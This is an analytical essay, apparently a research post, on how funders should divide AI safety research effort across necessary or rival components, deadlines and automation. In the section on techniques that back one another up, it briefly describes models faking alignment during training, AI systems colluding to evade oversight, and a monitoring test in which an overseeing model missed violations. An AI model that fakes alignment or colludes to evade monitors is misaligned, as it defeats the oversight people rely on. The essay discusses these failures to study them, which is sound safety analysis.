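Suppose safety requires a slow component, which arrives in year 10 on average, and a quick one, which arrives in year 3 on average. Both arrival dates are lognormal, each with a standard deviation equal to its average. The gains are again in percentage points.

| Deadline | Slow component ready | Quick component ready | Both ready | Gain from a month saved on the slow one | Gain from a month saved on the quick one |
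|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.9% | 18% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Year 2 | 6% | 47% | 3% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Year 3 | 15% | 66% | 10% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Year 10 | 66% | 97% | 64% | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Even with a close deadline, speeding up the slow component is worth more in every row, because finishing the quick one is useless without it. The slow component would have to progress about three and a half times as fast to have an even chance of being ready by year 2. AI may speed up safety research as well. If it doubled the pace of the slow component, the chance of having that component by year 2 would rise from 6% to 25%. But METR's estimate is about the capabilities of AI models, so it is weak evidence that safety research will speed up as much.

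If the two items were rival approaches, a close deadline would strongly favour speeding up the quick one. With a deadline in year 1, a month saved on the quick one would be worth about 13 times as much as a month saved on the slow one. With a deadline in year 10, it would be worth about twice as much.

A close deadline can also reverse the advice to make necessary components more predictable. If the completion dates of two such components are each normally distributed with an average of year 5 and a standard deviation of 1 year, the chance that both are ready by year 2 is about 2 in a million. With a standard deviation of 3 years, it is 2.5%. Riskier methods become more attractive when the usual pace is too slow, because only an unusually fast result would arrive in time.

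Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that an unlikely early deadline deserves more attention than its probability suggests. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra unit of work has a larger effect. Using rough estimates from colleagues, he found that, counting only the direct effect of the work, extra resources were about three times as valuable if aimed at AI arriving within 20 years as at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, even though his colleagues thought the earlier period much less likely. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, resources aimed at the later period were about 50% more valuable.

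His models treat safety as one problem. The table partly supports him, since a month saved on either component is worth more with a deadline in year 3 than in year 10. But a month saved is worth much less with a deadline in year 1, because two small probabilities multiply. If safety depends on several slow components, a funder may do better to plan for deadlines a few years away than for the earliest ones.

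Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that assume more time than this and plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that year, and concludes that the world needs more time. In the example, the chance that both components are ready by the deadline rises from 3% to 10% if the deadline moves from year 2 to year 3, and to 7% if the slow component alone takes a year less. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose.

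## When an approach may never work and effort can be moved

The calculations so far assume that every component or approach eventually works, and that a funder allocates effort only once, at the start. But a reliable probe for deception may be impossible, and a funder who sees one project stall can move people to another.

When an approach may never work, the chance of success by a given date is a more useful measure than the expected finish date. If there is a 25% chance that none of the approaches will ever work, the average time to success is infinite, however quickly they might otherwise succeed.

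### Doubt as a reason to spread effort

Take two rival approaches, each with an even chance of working at all, independently of the other. If an approach works, it succeeds at a rate per year equal to the number of teams on it. A funder can pay for two teams for one year. The chances of success are

both teams on one approach: ½ × (1 − e⁻²) ≈ 43%

one team on each: 1 − [1 − ½ × (1 − e⁻¹)]² ≈ 53%

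If it were certain that both approaches could work, either plan would have a 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, chance of success, because only the total rate of success would matter. Spreading effort therefore helps only because it is uncertain whether each approach can work.

The first team has a 32% chance of success. A second team on the same approach adds 12 percentage points, while a second team on the other approach adds 22. The second team on the same approach helps only if the approach works and the first team fails to finish it within the year. The longer people work on an approach without success, the less likely it is to be one that works. If p is the initial chance that it works, then after K team-years without success the chance is

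p × e^(−K) / (p × e^(−K) + 1 − p)

If the probability that the approach can work starts at 50%, it falls to 27% after one team-year without success and 12% after two. The approach's hazard rate falls too, and a falling hazard rate is what favoured spreading effort before a deadline.

A bigger budget makes the difference larger. However much the funder spends on one approach, the chance of success can't exceed 50%, but with both approaches it can reach 75%.

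A funder who clearly favours one approach should start with it. If approach A has an 80% chance of working at all and B has 50%, both teams should work on A for about eight months. If A hasn't succeeded by then, its chance has fallen to 50%, the same as B's, and the teams should divide their effort equally. This plan gives a 70% chance of success within the year, compared with 69% for staying on A throughout, so a funder who is fairly confident in one approach loses little over such a short period by ignoring the other.

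For splitting teams between two approaches to help, one approach must also be able to work when the other can't. Two kinds of probe, for example, might both depend on models representing deception in a consistent way. If either both approaches can work or neither can, one team on each gives a 43% chance of success, the same as two teams on one. Francetich (2014), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, studies the opposite extreme, in which exactly one of two approaches can succeed and nobody knows which. In that case, with the numbers used here, one team on each gives a 63% chance. A funder should therefore look for a second approach that would still work if the assumption behind the first were false.

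### Trying approaches together or one after another

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argued that the US Air Force had most reason to run rival projects in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, when nobody knew which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing it will take another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it will take another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force then finishes one design, choosing a good one if the tests found any.

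The table gives the averages for several plans. The last column adds $1 million for each month, which is what Nelson assumed delay would cost.

| Plan | Development cost | Time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 50.8 months | $139 million |
| Three in parallel | $91 million | 46.5 months | $137 million |
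| Four in parallel | $96 million | 43.9 months | $140 million |
| Up to three in series | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146 million |

Building two prototypes is quicker and cheaper than building one, even though the Air Force throws one of them away. The second prototype costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves an average of $12 million later. If each month of delay is counted as a $1 million cost, building three prototypes is best.

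The last row shows Scherer's reply to Nelson, who compared only plans that build all the prototypes at once. The Air Force could instead build one prototype at a time, adding another only if tests showed the last design was poor, up to a total of three. This plan takes longer but costs less than any of the parallel plans, because the Air Force often doesn't need the second or third prototype. It is better than building two prototypes in parallel only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

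Most funders can mix the two methods. Scherer calculated the best plans for a search in which each trial takes a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and in which success brings $25,000 a year for about two decades. If all the trials must run in the first year, the best plan is to run 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If they can run over two years, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials and gives an 83% chance. A second round raised the expected profit substantially, but third and fourth rounds added little.

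It is also cheaper to start with fewer trials and run more in each later round if the earlier ones fail. For trials with a 5% chance of success each and a target of 95% overall, Scherer found that the cheapest schedule over six rounds was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 trials. Running trials one after another becomes more attractive when each failure teaches researchers how to improve the next attempt, and running them at the same time becomes more attractive when teams can learn from one another as they work. The more valuable the result, the more approaches a funder should back at once, because waiting loses more value while duplicated work costs the same.

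The best-known case of parallel research is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the US authorities were supporting five methods of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four of them to production. According to Scherer, the experts' ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, supplied the material for the Hiroshima bomb.

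If the authorities had backed only the method that ranked first at some point in those years, they might well have chosen badly. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, contrast the Manhattan Project with Polaris, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. They see exploring different solutions at the same time, as the Manhattan Project did, as a way to deal with unforeseeable uncertainties. But the Manhattan Project was a single case with an enormous budget and an unusually valuable goal, so it doesn't show how many approaches an ordinary funder should support.

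There is some evidence from ordinary research too. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific laboratories allocate their resources, used simulations to estimate that the laboratories would have produced substantially less work, and received substantially fewer citations for it, if they had not explored.

Parallel work is worth paying for only until it becomes clear which approach to choose. Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) describes it as a way to get better information, keep options open and insure against a bad outcome. They concluded from studies of real projects and a simulation that managers could collect the cost figures needed to decide when to use it, and that ignoring these figures was expensive.

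### When failure may mean that the problem is hard

The centrifuge failed in 1942 but later became the preferred way for poorer countries to enrich uranium, so its early failure did not mean that the approach could never work. Similarly, when two years of work on a probe have produced nothing, a funder often can't tell whether the probe is a bad idea or detecting deception is slow by any method.

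*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can divide one unit of effort in any way among approaches that may never work. At any time, the solver can pay a fixed cost to start a new approach, which has a given chance of being valid. The problem is either easy or hard, and every valid approach succeeds at a higher rate if the problem is easy. The solver can observe only whether an approach has succeeded yet.

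If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach for a set time, drop it, start another, and never go back. The time spent on each approach is longer if new approaches take more effort to start, and shorter if valid approaches tend to succeed quickly.

If the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to earlier approaches. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. Starting an approach costs a tenth of what success is worth. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and then on a second until time 2.12. If neither has succeeded, the solver works on both until time 2.25 and then starts a third. The table shows how the prospects change over time.

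| Time without success | Chance that the first approach is valid | Chance that the problem is hard | Expected success rate of the first approach | Expected success rate of a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1.06 | 41% | 60% | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 2.12 | 43% | 69% | 0.52 | 0.98 |

While the solver works on the second approach without success, the first becomes slightly more likely to be valid. The second approach's failure so far suggests that the problem is hard, which would explain why the first had produced nothing. The first approach's expected success rate barely changes, because it is more likely to be valid but would probably be slow. A new approach now looks clearly worse than it did before. Its expected success rate would still be the highest, but not by enough to make it worth starting immediately, so the solver returns to the old approaches for a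 while.

Wu proves that the amount of work each approach gets before the solver starts another keeps rising, so a funder who follows this plan becomes more patient as failures accumulate. If a hard problem only takes longer to solve, the solver never stops adding new approaches. After enough failure, the most likely explanation is that all the approaches so far were invalid, and the solver learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on an invalid approach. The solver's estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back towards its starting value. But if a hard problem may be impossible, the solver stops adding approaches after a certain number.

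In the model, all new approaches are equally promising, and returning to an old one takes no extra effort. In practice, the research team may have dispersed by the time a funder wants to return to its approach. If restarting an approach takes a lot of effort, a funder has a reason to keep a few people on it instead of closing it completely.

Wu also considers an investor who pays someone to solve the problem but can't see what that person is working on. If the solver bears the cost of starting new approaches but receives only part of the value of success, the solver tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. A researcher with a safety grant may be in a similar position, because learning a new method takes a lot of effort and most of the benefit goes to other people. A funder could pay the costs of changing direction.

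### Moving effort between necessary components

When every component is necessary, the people who complete the first one could then work on whatever remains, but among rival approaches the first success ends the search and nobody has to move.

Suppose two components are both necessary and certain to be feasible, and each succeeds at a rate of 1 per year for every unit of effort. A funder has one unit of effort in total. If the funder keeps half a unit on each component throughout, the first success takes one year on average. The second takes another two years on average because half the effort is then idle, so the average total is three years. If the funder instead moves all the effort to the remaining component after the first success, the second takes only one more year on average, which reduces the average total to two years.

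If effort can be moved, the average is still two years whether the funder puts everybody on one component and then on the other, or starts with any division between them. With five such components, a fixed equal split takes 11.4 years on average, while moving the effort takes five.

This gain comes entirely from uncertainty about how much work each component needs. If both components needed exactly one year of everybody's work, an equal split would finish them together after two years, and moving people would gain nothing.

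Moving effort also changes which speed-ups are valuable. Suppose one component now needs three years of the whole team's work on average and the other needs one year. If half the team always works on each, cutting the longer component's average by a month brings the finish forward by 1.9 months, and cutting the shorter one's by a month brings it forward by 0.9. If the team can move freely, either cut brings the finish forward by one month, because the finish date then depends on the total amount of work. The funder no longer needs to guess which component will be last and should buy whichever reduction is cheapest.

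Choi and Gerlach (2011), in *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, reach a similar result for a single firm that needs two innovations and can work on only one at a time. The order doesn't matter unless success with one teaches the firm about the other. With two firms, the best plan is for each to start on a different innovation and, once one is achieved, for both to work on the other.

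Rivalry can prevent this. In one of their examples, two firms have two periods to produce innovations A and B. A firm working on A is certain to succeed in one period, while a firm working on B has a 50% chance in each period. If the firms start on different innovations, the chance of having both by the end is 88%. But each firm prefers to start on A, because a patent on A guarantees a share of the profits from the final product. Both then work on A in the first period, and the chance falls to 75%. Safety researchers seldom compete for patents, but if they compete to publish first, too many may work on the easier components for the same reason.

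### Which doubtful component to try first

If every component is certain to be feasible, the order in which researchers work on them affects neither the average time nor the total work. The order matters when a necessary component may be impossible, because if it is, work on the others is wasted.

Eric "Astro" Teller of Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, illustrated this with a story about training a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. He advised starting with the monkey, because building the pedestal first feels like progress but is useless if nobody can train the monkey.

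Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026), in *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*, a preliminary paper, examine when this is right. In the simplest version, each component allows only one attempt. An attempt at component i costs cᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ. Whoever tries the monkey first pays for the monkey, and pays for the pedestal only if the monkey succeeds. Monkey first is therefore cheaper if

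c_M + p_M × c_P < c_P + p_P × c_M

which is the same as

(1 − p_M) / c_M > (1 − p_P) / c_P

So we should first try the component with the higher chance of failure per dollar. Suppose that the monkey costs $4 million and has a 50% chance of success, while the pedestal costs $0.5 million and has a 90% chance. The chance of failure per million dollars is 0.125 for the monkey and 0.2 for the pedestal, so the pedestal should come first, even though it will probably succeed. If the pedestal cost $1 million, its ratio would fall to 0.1 and the monkey should come first. If the pedestal were certain to succeed, it should come last whatever it cost.

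*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) similarly recommends starting with the tasks that provide the most information per unit of time, instead of working from easiest to hardest.

#### When failure shows only gradually

Research rarely fails at a clear moment. In the main model of Smirnov and colleagues, component i is feasible with probability pᵢ. If it is feasible, it succeeds at a constant rate λᵢ while the team works on it; otherwise it never succeeds. Work costs c per unit of time, and the team receives the reward R only when every component is complete. The team can switch components or abandon the project at any point.

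With one component left, the team should continue as long as the reward, multiplied by the expected success rate, is greater than the cost of the work. This gives a stopping time of

T = (1/λ) × ln[(p / (1 − p)) × (Rλ − c) / c]

If p is 50%, the success rate is 1 per year and the reward is worth ten years of work, the team should give up after 2.2 years without success. By then the chance that the component is feasible has fallen to 10%.

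Smirnov and colleagues prove that a team with several components left should choose one and work on it until it succeeds, or abandon the whole project if it takes too long. The team should never switch components because progress is slow. Lack of success makes both the current component and the whole project look worse, so there is less reason to spend money on any other component. With rival approaches, bad news about one is instead a reason to try another.

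A developer can give up on a project and still pursue safety in other ways. For example, a developer who concludes that one claim in a safety case can't be supported might look for a different argument or decide not to deploy the system. The sooner the developer reaches that conclusion, the more time there is to pursue an alternative.

The less likely a component is to be feasible, the better it is to start with, as Teller's advice implies. But Smirnov and colleagues show that a team should start with the more feasible component if it might still fail and they can build it quickly enough, however doubtful the other component is.

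An example shows how the two considerations conflict. The monkey has a 50% chance of being feasible and takes two years on average if it is. The pedestal has a 90% chance of being feasible. Success is worth 100 years of the team's work, and the future is not discounted. The table gives the project's expected value, also in years of the team's work.

| Average time to build the pedestal, if it is feasible | Monkey first | Pedestal first |
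|---|---|---|
| Three months | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| One year | 38.4 | 38.1 |

The advice to start with the monkey is wrong in the first row and right in the second, but in both rows the order makes a difference of only three or four months of the team's work. If both components are feasible and the team doesn't give up, the project takes the same total time in either order, so a better order mainly saves work on projects that were going to fail.

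Smirnov and colleagues prove a simpler rule for "moonshots", projects with a very large reward. The team should start with the component that would succeed faster if it were feasible, and use the chance of feasibility only to break ties. When the reward is huge, the team will persist for a long time before giving up, so it can waste a great deal of work on an impossible component. If a component would normally succeed quickly, the team can tell sooner that it is impossible.

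This contradicts Teller's advice in the cases it was meant for, but the reward may have to be extremely large. In the second row of the table, the pedestal is the faster component, but it should come first only if success is worth more than about 30,000 years of the team's work, or $30 billion for a team that costs $1 million a year. A result essential for preventing a catastrophe could be worth more than that, but most other research results aren't.

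For ordinary rewards, Smirnov and colleagues suggest ranking the components by a simple index:

(1 − discounted chance of success) / expected cost

Both quantities assume that the team works on the component for as long as it would if no others were left. This is the gradual version of the rule for single attempts. It was tested on two-component projects with randomly chosen costs, rates and probabilities. The team could stop at the best time for whichever component came first. For every size of reward, following the index gave the best possible result in at least 97.5% of the projects worth starting, and the average loss was below 0.15% of the project's value.

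The advice never to switch components depends on the kind of uncertainty. If both components are certainly feasible but may be slow, trying each for a while can be best. In an example from Smirnov and colleagues, each component takes either about five weeks or two years on average, and success is worth two and a half years of work, so the project isn't worth finishing if both components are slow. The best plan is to spend about eight weeks on each and give up if neither is complete.

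A funder can also improve the odds for a doubtful component by adding a rival approach to it. If one necessary component has a 50% chance of being feasible and another has 90%, the chance that both are feasible is 45%. Adding a second, independent approach with the same odds as the existing one would raise this to 68% for the first component, or to 50% for the second. Money for backup approaches should therefore usually go to the harder component, even if starting with the easier one costs less.

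### How hard it is to move effort

The gains from moving effort depend on how well people can do the new work. A specialist in reading a model's internal activations can't immediately take over a proof about debate, and may never be as good at it as the people already working on it.

In the earlier example, the two components take three years with a fixed split and two years if everybody can move. Suppose the people who finish first need some training before they can help with the other component, while its original team keeps working on it.

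| Training time | Average time to finish both | Chance of finishing both within two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 59% |
| Six months | 2.2 years | 53% |
| One year | 2.4 years | 47% |
| Two years | 2.6 years | 40% |
| Nobody can move | 3.0 years | 40% |

Six months of training still leaves most of the benefit, and two years leaves more than a third if there is no deadline. With a deadline in year 2, two years of training is useless. If AI systems will take over AI research within a year or two, a funder should count only on people who can change projects within a few months.

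If only half of the people who finish first can help with the other component, but they can do so immediately, the average is 2.3 years, which still achieves two thirds of the possible gain. Adding people to the other component may also bring diminishing returns. If doubling the number of people raises its pace by only 41%, as in the square-root relationship that Gan assumes for capability research, the average is 2.4 years.

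Funders may find it easier to move money and computing power than people. In the earlier example, where components A, B and C are all necessary, saving a month on C today brings the finish forward by 0.51 months on average. If the funder waits until two of the three have arrived, it knows which one is last, and saving a month on it brings the finish forward by a full month, provided at least a month of work remains. Waiting is therefore better if late money saves more than 51% as much time on a component as early money would. It may save less, since hiring takes time and the last steps of a project are often the hardest to divide. Still, funders have a reason to keep some of their budget in reserve.

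Specialised teams that can't move have a different reason to wait. Biagi and Denicolò (2014), in *Timing of Discovery and the Division of Profit With Complementary Innovations*, find that it is sometimes best to pursue necessary innovations one at a time in a fixed order, even when researchers could work on them all at once. But when each innovation belongs to a separate specialised firm, all the firms may delay, because each would like the others to succeed before it invests in work that is worthless if theirs fails. Biagi and Denicolò conclude that firms that succeed early should receive a larger share of the profits than later ones.

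## Whether AI safety research needs every component or only one

Saving a month on the slowest piece of research is usually the best choice if every piece is necessary and the worst if any one is enough. A funder therefore has to judge which case is closer to the truth, and people who work on AI safety disagree. Some expect safety techniques to back one another up. Others think that a few slow results delay everything else, or that the main obstacle is outside the research.

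### Techniques that back one another up

Nuclear power plants have several layers of protection, so a failure in one layer need not cause an accident. Engineers call this "defence in depth", and some AI developers want to do the same. Only one safety technique would then have to work, so none would have to be perfect.

The benefit of using several safety techniques depends on whether they fail together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%.

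Even partial overlap between the techniques' failures removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose each technique has a 10% chance of failing. That includes a 5% chance of some condition that defeats every technique, and the rest of the risk is independent. Adding a second technique cuts the chance that all of them fail from 10% to 5.3%, but adding eight more only cuts it to 5.0%.

To see how far real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail:

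- *cost*: developers are unwilling to pay for the technique, often because it makes their systems less capable
- *capability jumps*: AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly
- *early deception*: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- *collusion*: AI systems help one another evade oversight
- *emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general
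- *hard evaluation*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- *bad generalisation*: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
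| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A capable model learns from a weaker supervisor | The same six |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a human judges | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts such as honesty inside a model | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion are unclear |
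| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |

Dung and Mai based these scores on argument and a reading of the literature, not experiments, and call them highly uncertain. They also judge iterated amplification more harshly in their discussion than in their scores, warning that AIs working on separate subtasks might deceive people or collude.

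The three techniques that add the least overhead to current models share nearly all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but add much more overhead. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since bad generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

A funder should consider whether a new technique fails in the same circumstances as existing ones, as well as how often it fails. Suppose the existing technique has a 10% chance of failing. If a second technique fails in exactly the same circumstances, the chance that both fail is still 10%. If it instead fails half the time, but independently of the first, that chance drops to 5%.

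Shared weaknesses can also turn a best-shot case back into a weakest-link case. Suppose developers can combine techniques and need at least one that withstands each condition. Leaving cost aside, since a cheap technique does not make an expensive one affordable, the finish date is

F = max over conditions k of (the earliest Tᵢ among techniques that withstand k)

According to the table, only Scientist AI withstands bad generalisation. If it will be ready in year 9 and everything else by year 4, the work finishes in year 9 even if debate is ready a month sooner. Scientist AI may not be compatible with the other techniques, because it requires a new design and a different way of training.

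One recent test suggests that the benefits of safeguards do not simply add up. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked the records of another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, but 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. In other tests, reading the reasoning has helped.

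### Research that takes decades however many people work on it

A toy model from 2022 illustrates the opposite view. Suppose that aligning AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that adding people does not speed up.

If all four slow pieces start now, the research takes 25 years. Thirty-six people could complete the other 900 person-years of work in parallel in that time, so hiring more would not finish the research sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the slow pieces, even if the project also completes all the parallel work. The model was a reply to researchers who defend work that advances AI capabilities on the grounds that it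 advances alignment more.

Speeding up only one of the four slow pieces is also useless in this model, because all four finish at the same time. Finishing all four a year sooner gives the researchers an extra year of margin, as does delaying AGI by a year.

The result is less extreme if the durations are uncertain. Suppose the four slow pieces take 25 years each on average, and their durations are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 years. Each piece is equally likely to finish last, so shortening one by a month brings the completion of all four forward by a quarter of a month on average. The chance that all four are ready by the time AGI arrives is 11% if it arrives in year 26, and 3% if it arrives two years sooner.

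Supporters of this view expect the slow pieces to be theoretical work, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. They point out that general relativity required years of concentrated thought by one person, and that some fields have advanced only when a new generation grew up with better concepts. By contrast, many people can share the work of studying how current models behave.

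Critics reply that mathematics and theoretical physics are unusually hard to divide among researchers, whereas engineering has advanced very quickly in wartime. Supporters answer that engineers can work in parallel only after someone has figured out what to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage.

A more basic objection is that safety may not require a complete theory. If practical methods are good enough for today's models, developers could use those models to help align slightly more capable ones, and repeat this for as long as the methods remain good enough. The slow theoretical research would then be one approach among several, and other work would not have to wait for it.

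It is also hard to tell which research is slow, and researchers may learn some of this only by doing the parallel work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, may have sequential steps, some of which may require more capable models. For example, researchers could make little sense of the patterns that small image-recognition networks learned, but could interpret most of those in larger networks. Where a step requires more capable models, delaying AI capabilities also delays that part of safety research.

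The 25 years may now matter less than whether AI can shorten them. With a deadline three years away, the slow parts would have to progress more than eight times as fast. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, so AI can clearly help with some theoretical work. But a mathematical conjecture is stated precisely and people can check a proof of it, whereas in alignment theory the difficult part is often finding the right question.

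### When institutions are the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises AI companies' plan to automate this research, and distinguishes a "big" version that assumes the bottleneck is a lack of AI capability. On that assumption, more capable models would be more dangerous but would also produce safety research faster. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

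Public documents offer some support for this. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who used what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published to describe a typical AI developer. They found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but they could not find who would withdraw it. The companies may have assigned these jobs privately, so this is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of nobody being responsible.

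Competition can also stop a company from acting on a safety finding. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after discovering how good its Astra model was at hacking. Outside testers then told the company that they could not tell whether the model was safe. More research might have given them a clearer answer, but OpenAI released the model without waiting for one.

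If a developer needs a year to test and adopt a finished method, that year comes after all the research. Shortening it by a month always brings adoption forward by a month, which is about twice the gain from saving a month on C in the earlier example, where components A, B and C are all necessary. If there is only a 40% chance that developers will use the results, every speed-up of the research is worth 40% as much as if they were certain to use them.

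Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the bottleneck in alignment is instead human researchers, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents to work on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers on it. They think that handing well-specified problems to such agents would free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

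Both views could be right about different stages. If automation produces results faster than a company can check and adopt them, progress is limited by the company's capacity to do that work rather than by a shortage of researchers.

### Automation speeds up some components more than others

AI is already good at some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study that Anthropic published, gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the best one still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But the agents could measure their progress with benchmarks or automated audits, and according to the study, the results may not extend to open-ended research. The 28 researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

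In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, doing conceptual work, and making particular systems more aligned. He thinks experiments suit current AI best. Designing a good benchmark is often the hardest part of an experimental project, but he groups it with conceptual work because it requires deciding what to aim for.

One informal forecast scored ten research areas on how much AI could speed them up, using factors such as task length and how easily people can check the results. The five capability areas averaged 6.5 out of 10, and the five safety areas averaged 5.2. The table shows the safety scores with and without a factor that raises the score of areas where a shortage of computing power doesn't limit progress.

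| Safety area | Score | Score without the computing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Control: preventing harm from models that may be misaligned | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Scalable oversight, which includes debate | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Alignment theory | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Alignment theory comes last either way, because it depends on new insights and progress is hard to detect. It scores as high as 4.0 only because it needs so little computing power. The ratings combine one person's judgement with answers from AI models, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

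*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives another reason for safety research to lag. AI can learn a task by trying it and seeing what happens, but this would be dangerous for some alignment tasks. For example, a developer cannot safely give a superintelligent system the chance to seize power to test whether it would.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes some comfort in evaluation being difficult in many fields, including capability research. This difficulty should slow capability research too and give companies a commercial reason to solve it. But he adds that mistakes in other fields may be less serious, and that the solutions could come too late.

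#### How an accelerated component stops being the bottleneck

Suppose A, B and C are all necessary, with typical dates 6, 8 and 10 years away and the same uncertainty as in the earlier example. C involves mostly measurable work, and AI moves its typical date from year 10 to year 4. The expected finish then comes only two years sooner. C's chance of being last falls from 0.51 to 0.19, while B's rises from 0.31 to 0.51. Even if C were ready today, the expected finish would come only 2.8 years sooner than it would have without AI's help.

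The same thing happens within a single component. Suppose half the work is running experiments and half is interpreting them, and AI makes the experiments ten times as fast. The overall effect depends on how the two kinds of work fit together:

| How the work fits together | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| Separate teams do each half, and each result requires both | No faster |
| The same people do both halves, one after the other | 1.8 times as fast |
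| Extra experiments can partly replace interpretation | About 3.2 times as fast |

The second row uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. The total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, and faster experiments could at most double the pace. In the third row, the overall speed is the square root of the product of the two speeds, which is one simple way to represent partial substitution.

People disagree about which row describes AI research. Those who expect bottlenecks add that workers may overestimate how much a new model helps, because they think of the tasks that used to take up their time and overlook the ones that now slow them down. Others reply that many supposed bottlenecks are not strict, since better algorithms can partly make up for a lack of computing power and managers can move people to whatever is slowest.

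The available figures suggest that the overall speedup is much smaller than the growth in AI's share of the work. According to a letter from AISI's leaders to the UK prime minister, reported by Inc. Russia, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the research. Yet METR found an overall acceleration at Anthropic of only about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to 80,000 Hours.

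Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration of AI R&D, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. But if capability research doubles its pace while the slowest component of safety research, such as alignment theory, does not speed up, researchers will have less time to finish that component.

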